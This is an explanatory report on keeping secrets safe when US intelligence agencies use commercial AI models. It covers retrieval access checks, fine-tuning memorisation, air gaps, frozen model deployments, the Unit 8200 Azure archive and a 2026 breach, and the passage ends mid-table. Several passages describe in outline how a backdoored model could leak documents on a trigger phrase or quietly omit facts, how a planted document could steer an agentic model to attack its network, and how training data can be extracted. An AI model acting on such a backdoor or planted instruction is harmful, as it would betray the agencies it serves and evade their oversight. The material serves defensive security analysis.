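# Protecting classified information in intelligence agencies' AI systems built from commercial and open-source parts

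## What must be kept secret, and where an AI system can leak it

Intelligence agencies gather information that foreign governments, armed groups and criminals want to keep hidden, and pass it to the officials and soldiers who can use it. Much of the work is reading, translating and summarising, and American agencies now give part of it to generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of earlier text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop the strongest ones for the general market. An agency that wants one will usually rent or download it, run it on computers that another company may own, and connect it to the agency's files.

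It is hard to tell from outside how widely agencies use language models on secret material. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that analysts increasingly use them in classified settings to process raw collection, draft reports and look for patterns in very large datasets. Officials have confirmed less. Bajak (2024) found in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that runs on unclassified data. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, would not tell Bajak whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

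Classified networks are those that security officials have accredited to hold secrets, and they are separate from all other networks, which are unclassified. Some classified networks are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. An air gap blocks the most obvious route for a leak, but it doesn't determine who inside the network may see what.

### Why the source can matter more than the fact

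In an invented case, a quality inspector in a foreign missile plant, whom the CIA has recruited, reports that one batch of fuel valves leaks in hard frost. The managers have hushed up the fault, and six people know of it. The report is valuable to American planners because missiles from that batch may fail in winter. The inspector is probably more valuable, because next year she may report on the replacement valve or a new engine. If her country's security service learns that the United States knows about the valve, it can narrow its search for the source to those six people.

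Agencies call the people, sensors and techniques they use to obtain intelligence their sources and methods. Federal law makes the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the 18 agencies, responsible for protecting these, separately from any decision to classify the facts they yield. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a dispute over the names of researchers and institutions in MKULTRA, a Cold War CIA programme of research into "brainwashing". The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names. It also let the CIA withhold their institutions' names, because a knowledgeable observer could often identify a researcher from the institution. The justices wrote that foreign services are expert at deducing sources from "seemingly unimportant details". They gave the example of an obscure East European technical journal that anyone may buy, which could lose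 its value as a source if it became known that the CIA subscribes to it.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, accepted the result but objected to the breadth of the majority's definition of "intelligence source." He would have limited it to people who supply information under an express or implied promise of confidentiality. The inspector qualifies under either definition. The two differ on public and purchased data, where the majority's definition protects even the fact that an agency is looking at such data.

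### How the rules sort secrets

Most American secrecy rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama issued in 2009. Officials may classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage its disclosure would do. The level depends on the expected damage to national security: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

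To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that this person requires this specific information for an authorised government task. Intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes is restricted further. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) places such material within formal access control systems, where each compartment is open only to people approved for it, whatever their general clearance.

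The inspector's name and her original report go into a compartment that perhaps thirty people can open. A less detailed version ("some missiles of this type may fail in extreme cold") is classified Secret and goes to thousands. When agencies reuse certain older reports without the originator's consent, ODNI requires them first to remove "all references and inferences" to sources and methods. Inferences are harder to remove, because a batch number would identify the inspector as surely as her job title.

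Secrets spread into new documents through derivative classification, which the order defines as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. An analyst who uses the valve report in a study of missile reliability must carry the report's markings into the study and list the sources. Nearly all classified documents are created this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) cites 58,501 original classification decisions in fiscal 2017 against 49 million derivative ones. The ratio is rough, and that is the last year with government-wide figures, because the agencies' data were too inconsistent to keep publishing. The order's definition also describes much of what language models do. Mulchandani told Bajak that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty"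 where information comes from. That is hard when a model blends fifty documents into a paragraph.

Under the order's compilation rule, officials may also classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals. Suppose a customs record shows the plant reordering valves, a local newspaper mentions a cancelled winter test, and a job advertisement seeks a specialist in low-temperature seals. Each item is public, but together they point to the fault, so an agency file that combines them could be classified. Finding such a combination used to take people days. A language model with access to purchased data may produce it in reply to a casual question, with nothing in the inputs to warn anyone.

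### The parts of an agency's AI system

The system's bottom layer is the chips, in data centres that the agency or a cloud company runs. The second layer is the data: intercepted messages, agents' reports, satellite images, and whatever the agency has bought or copied from the internet. The third is the model, along with the search tools that find documents for it to work from. The top layer is the application, which includes the screen where an analyst types a question and the code that checks who the analyst is.

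Osiris is an example of this arrangement on the unclassified side. Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, says in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that other AI tools first process the raw material, a large language model then summarises it, and a chatbot takes questions about the result. The language models come from several companies, which Mulchandani declined to name. On the classified side, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude reached Defense Department networks through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud division. A classified question to Claude there depended on products from all three companies, plus any free software libraries inside them.

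The model itself is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the text it produces. A large model has many billions of them, stored in files that a person can copy. The developer of a closed model keeps those files and sells their use, as a service or under licence. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private machine and alter it. People usually call these "open-source models", which can be confusing here because Osiris handles open-source intelligence. That term means information from public or purchasable sources and is unrelated to open-source software. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, used the software sense when he listed open source, proprietary-model companies and infrastructure companies as suppliers for classified networks.

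Both closed and open-weight models pose risks to secrecy. A closed model makes the agency depend on a supplier, who may see the questions or run the machines that process them, and who can change the model. An agency can run an open-weight model in a locked room with no supplier present, but any foreign intelligence service can download and study the same file, and the agency has to trust whoever made the model and whoever hosted the download.

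### Four ways to give a model knowledge

A model as supplied by its developer contains no information about the inspector's valve. An analyst who wants the model's help with the report has to give it that information, and where the secret ends up depends on how the analyst does so.

The simplest way to give the model the report is to paste it into the question. The model uses the pasted text to compute its answer, but its weights don't change, so it retains nothing about the valve once the session closes. The surrounding system may still hold the report in the chat history, the server's logs, or any copy the operator keeps for troubleshooting. Anyone who can read those records can read the report, including the detail that narrows the suspects to six.

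Retrieval does this pasting automatically. Software cuts the agency's documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts a question the same way and fetches the nearest passages, which the model reads along with the question. The weights again stay unchanged. The valve report remains in the document store, and a second copy, in passages and numbers, sits in the search index. Keeping the report secret now depends on whether the software checks the asker's compartments before fetching. If the search tool runs under a single account that can open every file, a logistics officer who asks about cold-weather missile performance may get a summary of the inspector's words. A badly worded refusal can also leak information. "One document on this plant is outside your access" reveals that a document exists, and for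 this reason the executive order lets agencies neither confirm nor deny that records exist.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it changes the weights. The software repeatedly has the model predict each next word in passages from the agency's reports, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The agency wants the model to learn general skills, such as fluency in the jargon of missile engineering, but the model also memorizes some passages, which it may later reproduce. The valve report's influence is then spread across the weights, and because every user gets answers from the same weights, the report's list of permitted readers no longer protects what the model has memorized. John Beieler, ODNI's head of AI, told Bajak in 2024 that deleting one item from a language model with a firm guarantee of forgetting "is not a thing that is possible".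 The practical remedy is to discard the altered copy and fine-tune a clean one without the report.

Training from scratch starts with random weights and builds the whole model from chosen data. A report that appears once among many millions might leave little trace, but analysts will have quoted the valve report in a dozen later, derivatively classified papers, and repetition makes memorization more likely. There is also no clean earlier version to return to, so removing the report means repeating the entire training run. Agencies still have reason to train from scratch. In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked industry for a new type of generative model built around the imagery it collects, because existing ones, its innovation director told Bajak, "don't understand the basics of geography". The Pentagon's 2026 plan to train models on classified data raises the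 same difficulty for text.

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency's chief AI officer to determine whether a model that has taken in classified data could reasonably be expected to "reveal or recreate" it. If not, staff mark the model's output as they would comparable human work. If so, every output by default takes the highest level and most restrictive markings of everything the model was exposed to, although staff may mark a given output differently where classification guidance warrants it. The model must also run on computers approved for whatever it could recreate. Under the default, if a model were fine-tuned on thirty compartments, only a person approved for all thirty could read its answers, even to a question about grammar. That is safe but makes the model nearly useless, so the determination matters a great deal, and ODNI left the guidelines for making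 it to its own chief AI officer. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a new memorandum has since replaced the Biden-era one whose goals ICD 505 advances, but ICD 505's classification clauses do not cite the old memorandum.

### Four routes out

Secrets can leak through the supplier. A company that hosts a model may keep questions and answers, its engineers may read them while fixing a fault, and an intruder in its systems may copy them. Questions can be revealing even when they include nothing classified. An analyst who asks a commercial chatbot on an unclassified network how a particular valve behaves at minus thirty degrees tells the operator which valve interests the US government. The journal subscription in *CIA v. Sims* posed the same risk, but a curious employee of the operator can search stored questions by keyword.

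A secret can also leak inside an agency, when an AI system reveals it to a colleague who isn't approved to see it. Weak access checks on retrieval are enough to cause this, as is a fine-tuned model that completes a sentence about the plant with a phrase from the report. Agencies faced a milder form of the problem before chatbots. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director of analysis, described to Bajak software that alerted analysts at home to overnight developments. Because the event itself would be classified, the software could only tell them to come in and look. An eavesdropper could still learn from the alert that something had happened.

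Tampering differs in that the attacker acts before the secret reaches the system. Someone alters a model, a software library or a training set, and the agency installs the result behind its defences. A doctored model might behave normally until a user types an agreed phrase, then print whatever documents are in its input. On an isolated network, the attacker would still need an insider to type the phrase, or a file that somebody later carries off the network. Another doctored model might leak nothing but leave valves out of every summary, which would help the missile plant's owners just as much.

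The last route is examination of the model itself by someone who has stolen the weights, captured a device that carries them or received them as an ally. It threatens only secrets that training has put into the weights. In extraction, the examiner prompts the model or analyses its weights to recover training text, and might get back the inspector's sentences nearly whole. In membership inference, the examiner tests only whether a particular item was in the training data. The examiner gives the model a sentence about the leaking valve, measures the probability the model assigns to each word, and does the same with similar sentences about faults that never occurred. Text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities. If the agency fine-tuned a public open-weight model, the examiner can also run the sentences through the original and compare the results. A clear result would not reveal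 the report or its author, but it would give the plant's security service strong grounds to think that the Americans had a report about the valve, and the service already knows which six people could have written one.

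## Company models on isolated classified networks, from GPT-4 in 2024 to the 2026 agreements

Someone who steals a model's weights can recover a secret file from them only if the model trained on it. The simplest protection is therefore to let a model read secret files without training on them. Microsoft built its first AI service for top-secret networks that way.

### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

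Manson reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024) that Microsoft had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection that only the US government could reach. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, described it as static, meaning it could read the files users gave it but would not learn from them. This kept the government's copy "clean" and prevented one person's question from resurfacing in another person's answer.

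The air gap and the static model are separate protections, though early accounts treated them as one. Defense One's *ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission* (2024) said users could not train the model because it was air-gapped, but a computer without internet access can train a model if it has enough chips and data. Chappell told DefenseScoop, for *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), that agencies "can fine tune it, they can add their own data". This is consistent with his description of the model as static if the supplied model stays fixed and agencies fine-tune a copy, which would no longer be clean. Agencies seem to have held back from doing so. As late as March 2026, models on classified networks were still only reading secret data, not training on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which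 summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The service went live on 2 May 2024, but officials then took at least eight months to test and accredit it. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the approval for Secret data to early February 2025 and the approval for Top Secret data to the first months of that year.

The Secret approval was at Impact Level 6. The Defense Department assigns Impact Levels to cloud services, with higher levels for more sensitive data. Level 2 is for information cleared for the public, Levels 4 and 5 are for unclassified information that laws or regulations still protect, and Level 6, the highest official level, is for information classified up to Secret. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems. Intelligence agencies approve Top Secret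 systems under their own directive, ICD 503. An Impact Level determines how strongly an operator must protect a whole computing environment, but not who may open which file inside it.

### Claude, and how a frozen model works

Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through the 2024 deal, under which Palantir ran the model inside its own software on Amazon's servers. By February 2026 Claude was the only AI chatbot on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which summarises a Reuters report. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's announcement a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that approval only allows an agency to switch a service on, and few agencies had done so. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely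 reliant on one model", as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

The fullest public account of how such a deployment works comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Michael warned in a memo that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the evidence on whether Anthropic could do so. Most of that evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, which is a reason for caution, but the government did not contradict it despite holding the deployed systems and having strong reason to do so. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic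 blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at an earlier hearing, government lawyers conceded they had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent, although they said an audit was under way.

According to the court, Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or its main contractor. Before anyone uses the model for real work, the cloud company and the department test it by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

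Once approved, the model runs with its weights frozen, which means the chips read the weights to compute an answer but never write to them. One copy can therefore serve people with access to different compartments. If an analyst has the model summarise the inspector's report, nothing from it stays in the weights for a logistics officer who uses the same copy later. By contrast, ODNI's default rule could mean that almost nobody may read a fine-tuned model's answers.

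The operator can set the software to erase the stored chat when the analyst logs off, but a security office that hopes to catch a disloyal employee needs records of who asked what. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic has supplied to national security customers since March 2025, keeps at least one such record through a monitoring program that logs risk scores for prompts. The program cannot block an answer. Anthropic receives no usage data and can see neither the scores nor the prompts.

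Anthropic also cannot patch Claude in place, so it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and testing begins again.

### Getting data across the gap

Isolated networks have to bring in model files, software fixes and the public news that analysts want to read alongside secret reports. Staff can carry files in on a disk, but for regular traffic agencies use cross-domain solutions, which are approved devices that pass selected data between networks of different classification levels. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps secure government networks, evaluates these devices.

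A typical device rebuilds each file instead of forwarding the original. One half receives the file, strips it down to plain content, checks that content against a fixed description of what such a file may contain, and scans it for malicious code. The other half builds a new file from the content that passed. For files moving to the more secret network, a data diode often connects the halves. The diode is an optical link with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no signal can travel back.

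Files moving to a less classified network need a different check because they might reveal classified information. The device looks for classification markings and forbidden words, and a person often has to approve the release.

AI models make both checks harder. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, and no rule can pick out the dangerous numbers among them. The device can confirm that the file is identical to the one the developer issued and contains no program, but it can't show how the model will behave. In the other direction, suppose a filter blocks the batch number of the leaking valves and the words "quality inspector". A model asked for a Secret version of the report might leave both out and write that "a handful of managers have hushed up a fault". That sentence would pass the filter but still tell the plant's security service where to look.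 A human reviewer might catch it, but would have far more to read when a model produces hundreds of summaries.

### Eight companies at Levels 6 and 7

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put companies' AI on its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The first list named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and the department added Oracle hours later. Together they supply cloud computing, chips and closed models, and Nvidia and the startup Reflection supply open-weight models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts and others were still settling terms. The department gave no dates or prices.

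Its stated purpose was to build a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*. Washington Technology also reported that the tools would arrive through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, but Vincent explains that GenAI.mil is unclassified and differs from the classified systems in suppliers, deployment methods and security levels. Some of the physical infrastructure for the classified systems already existed. Edwards reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026) that Oracle runs ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, which cover work up to Top Secret as well as special access programmes, which, like compartments, restrict access beyond ordinary clearance.

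Classified work moved off Claude quickly. About 90% of it had switched by September 2026, Michael told reporters, and Maven, the Palantir system that had used Claude, had been running on other models for months. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than ChatGPT or Claude.

In spring 2026 General Joshua Rudd announced in an internal email a separate task force to assess how commercial models can run safely on the most secret networks. Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force. An officer from Cyber Command runs the task force, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. The account comes from three people who spoke to Politico, whose report The Decoder summarised in *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. In August the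 NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". That could mean a copy on government machines or a service the company hosts, according to Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba*. The protections of a frozen, isolated copy apply only if the model runs on government machines.

### What an air gap doesn't stop

An air gap does not stop leaks by people with access to the network. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician, took Top Secret reports off an isolated network, first by typing out their contents and later by carrying printouts home. A model could have sped up his search by finding and summarising the most sensitive documents his account could open. Bringing in commercial AI can also add insiders. *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, an article in The Decoder, cites a Financial Times report that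 Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use. Nothing suggests that any of them has leaked anything, but giving company engineers access to a network means more people to vet.

Isolation also leaves other software to enforce the compartments within the network. If 10,000 people can use the isolated model and only thirty may open the compartment with the inspector's report, only the access checks on the model's file searches keep the report from the other 9,970. If those checks fail, the report can reach a colleague who is cleared for the network but not for the compartment, and border devices won't detect this because the report never leaves the network.

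A frozen model keeps its faults, and an air gap cannot remove data already in its weights. ODNI officials worried early on about what a model might already contain. John Beieler, ODNI's head of AI, told Bajak that he did not want to deploy a model and discover unanticipated information or behaviour in it two or three years later. One concern was personal data about Americans in the developer's original training text, which intelligence officers may have no authority to see.

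The developer's deliberate choices also stay in the model when it moves to an isolated network. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a separate Pentagon order excluding Claude, a month after the district court had struck down the supply chain designation under a narrower law. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The legal point is contested, and one of the three judges dissented. The technical premise is sound, though, because a refusal trained into the weights works equally well without a connection to the company. A hidden instruction would too, although the government offered no evidence that Claude contained one.

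Models can also be old by the time they reach classified networks. The public had used GPT-4 for more than a year when Microsoft's isolated copy went live, and for about two years when officials approved the service. Microsoft has since offered GPT-5.2 on its Secret and Top Secret clouds, but each replacement has to go through testing again. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, said at the hearing that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Approval is slow even for unclassified systems. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, and it became available there on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

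The delay is partly a secrecy problem, because people who find the approved tool poor have a better one at home. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to email. The official was comparing Claude with the unclassified platform and described no breach. Still, a twelvefold difference is a strong temptation to put a question that belongs on an official machine into a personal account, and an air gap cannot prevent that.

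### The Mythos test

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. American intelligence agencies tried it on their own classified systems. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, citing General Rudd, told a Senate committee that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* includes a more limited account that an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press on 23 June. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

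The correction covers only speed and the difference between finding a flaw and using it. In the Associated Press account, the official neither said how many systems had flaws nor denied that Mythos got into some of them later. Warner was passing on a briefing, and by "broke into" he may have meant only that Mythos found a list of weaknesses. Both accounts support the claim that Mythos found real flaws in highly protected systems within hours. The number of systems, and whether the model got into any of them, rest on one second-hand remark.

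Constantin (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the agencies were probing their own defences, and nobody has claimed that an enemy got in. Mythos must have had some access to the systems it examined, so the test measured how well the software would hold up against someone who already had a foothold, not whether an outsider could cross an air gap. The software seems to have held up badly. That makes the air gap more important, since it may be all that keeps a capable attacker away from weak software, but relying on it alone is risky. The programs that enforce compartments are software too, and a flaw in one of them could open the inspector's file to anyone on the network with a tool like Mythos.

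Older and custom-built systems are a particular worry because they are hard to modernise, and on an isolated network every fix must also be brought in from outside. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommend stronger isolation and detection now, along with segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. The models that agencies bring in are also a concern. A frozen copy of a model with strong hacking skills cannot send data back to its developer, but if analysts let it run programs and open files on its own, a tampered document could direct it to attack the surrounding network.

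### British and Australian top-secret clouds

Britain and Australia have made similar arrangements with Amazon. According to press reports in 2021, Britain's intelligence agencies signed a contract with the company that year to hold their secret material in data centres in Britain. In July 2024 the Australian government announced that Amazon would build it a top-secret cloud for at least A$2 billion, with three data centres in Australia and a planned start by 2027. Keeping the data centres in the country gives each government control of the buildings and the network, but Amazon is still subject to American law.

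Dependence on Washington is greater for AI models. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and the company disabled them for all customers. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that even the NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute. A frozen copy already running in a British or Australian data centre would have kept working, but replacing it would have required Washington's permission.

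## Two exposures outside classified networks: Unit 8200's Azure archive and the 2026 breach of a US open-source intelligence system

An agency can keep using a frozen model on its own isolated machines even if the company that made it objects, but it may not be able to keep using an archive on a company's commercial cloud, as Israel's military learned in September 2025.

### Unit 8200's calls on Microsoft's cloud

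Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly the counterpart of the NSA. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for giving the unit a separate area inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Engineers from both sides were building it by early 2022. +972 Magazine made the story public on 6 August 2025 in *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The reporters had 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, as well as leaked Microsoft documents.

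Unit 8200's own servers had room for the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it had labelled suspects. On Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel.

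The reporters equated that to about 200 million hours of audio, which is only a rough estimate. That works out to 128 kilobits per second, twice the rate of a standard landline call, so the same space would hold many more hours of compressed phone audio. But dozens of Israeli units rent Azure services, and the documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

The exposure revealed Unit 8200's methods, though nobody has reported a break-in at Azure. Readers learned that the unit recorded people it did not suspect of anything, that officers could go back to old calls, and that the recordings were stored mostly in the Netherlands. They also learned that a separate program called "noisy message" rated Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seemed. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts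 its Israel chief* (2026) adds, from the Guardian's reporting, that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, which it could then cross-reference with its AI targeting systems.

Members of armed groups who had assumed that Unit 8200 recorded only suspects' calls could now stop using the phone. Many Palestinians presumably already assumed that their calls were recorded, and there is no public evidence of how callers reacted. Some of the sources plainly disapproved of the project. One officer said that when colleagues wanted to arrest someone without good reason, they searched the archive for an excuse. Encryption does not stop insiders from disclosing a project they think the public should know about.

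After publication, the Israeli army denied that Microsoft was working, or had ever worked, with it on "the storage or processing of data". Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. It opened a review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the story. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that this evidence included the Israeli Defence Ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial.

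### What a supplier can see and switch off

Neither Microsoft nor its outside law firm looked at the content of the ministry's files, as the company repeats in its final update, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026). The lawyers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Microsoft therefore kept its privacy commitment, but it still knew how much storage the ministry used, in which country, and which AI services it ran.

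According to the Guardian's part of the investigation, Unit 8200 told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. An intelligence source said that Microsoft's Israeli executives were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that they could work it out because they knew the unit had run out of space for audio files.

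Some of the Microsoft engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200, which one source said made the work "much easier". A spy agency would see cleared former colleagues at its supplier as a protection. For Microsoft's headquarters they could be a risk, because a clearance can forbid employees to tell their own managers what a customer is doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the review looked at whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. In its final update, Microsoft said only that it is re-examining how it manages security clearances in certain countries.

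Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services, but continued to supply others. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* criticizes the company for never disclosing which ones it suspended. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Microsoft instead acted without any court involvement, enforcing its own terms of service after a newspaper story.

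The unit seems to have had time to prepare. Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands after the story appeared and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. By May 2026 some Israeli defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, which cites the Israeli daily Globes.

Not everything was saved, though, according to evidence from the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had collected 50 recordings from two of his phone lines and given six to the FBI. In a court filing, a Shin Bet representative stated that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The Yeshiva World's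 *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, which reported this in October 2026, notes that the recordings may still exist and that the court had not ruled on the copies. The defence used the filing to challenge the recordings' authenticity. The filing also made public which phone lines the recordings came from and where the Shin Bet kept them.

### What Anthropic could see and withhold

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the two sides gave different accounts of how much a supplier learns. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the raid used Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon. It also denied raising concerns with its partners beyond routine technical talks.

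The court evidence that Anthropic received no usage data or prompts from the Pentagon's copies is compatible with either version, because a company that can't see how customers use its model has to ask someone or read about it in the press. There was no exposure if Anthropic was right. If the official was right, the exposure happened in a conversation between two contractors, which no software setting could have prevented.

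The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic would withhold Claude from missile defence. The Washington Post reported that Emil Michael had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help stop an incoming nuclear missile. A defence official said Amodei had, in effect, told the military to call and work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence uses.

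Anthropic had much less power than Microsoft to withhold its technology. Microsoft was running the service on its own computers and could end it, which it did within weeks of opening its review. Anthropic had no access to the copies it had handed over, so it could only decline to supply the next version or train that version to refuse some requests before delivering it.

### The breach of November 2026

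On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that intruders had broken into a system that American intelligence agencies use to analyse public material. The report, carried by the Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), says the breach affected the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and ODNI, and exposed some of their unclassified information. The break-in happened several weeks earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*.

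An ODNI official said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems", but an intruder can copy files without disrupting anything. Unnamed people familiar with the matter went further and said that the breach involved no classified information. One source told the news site CyberScoop that the exposure was limited. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one person who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was over. The CIA declined to comment.

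Nobody has said publicly what the intruders could read, how they got in, or whether they took anything. The number of breached systems is also uncertain. The Associated Press described a breached CIA system, but IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* notes that the reports don't establish whether it was the same network the New York Times described.

Some people familiar with the matter believed that the hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released publicly in July 2026. Two of them told the New York Times that this and other early signs pointed to China, although investigators did not know who was responsible. The tool alone is weak evidence because anyone could get it, and security researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses around the world. CNN reported early indications that the intrusion may have originated in China, but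 could not say whether the Chinese government was involved.

The New York Times describes what the system does but does not name it. The description would fit Osiris, the CIA's chatbot for summarising public material, but also other tools, and no official has linked the system to Osiris.

Open-source intelligence systems are exposed by design because their analysts need access to outside websites, as WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) explains, citing the Washington Post. Fortune (2023) reported that officers working on classified networks often could not easily reach open data, which is one reason agencies build separate systems for it.

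### What a list of searches gives away

The record of how analysts use an open-source system can be more sensitive than the material in it, which is mostly harmless because anyone can read or buy it. Ben Bernstein, a cybersecurity adviser at the security company Huntress, told CyberScoop that access to analysts' searches could show what American intelligence agencies care about and where their blind spots are.

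The invented missile plant shows how. Suppose an analyst has read the classified report about valves that leak in hard frost, and goes to an unclassified machine to look for public information that supports it. Over four days, beginning on 4 March, the system records these entries under one account:

| Entry | What a reader of the log could infer |
|---|---|
| fuel valve seals, leakage below −30 °C | Someone is interested in a cold-weather fault |
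| the plant's name, valve suppliers | The fault concerns this plant |
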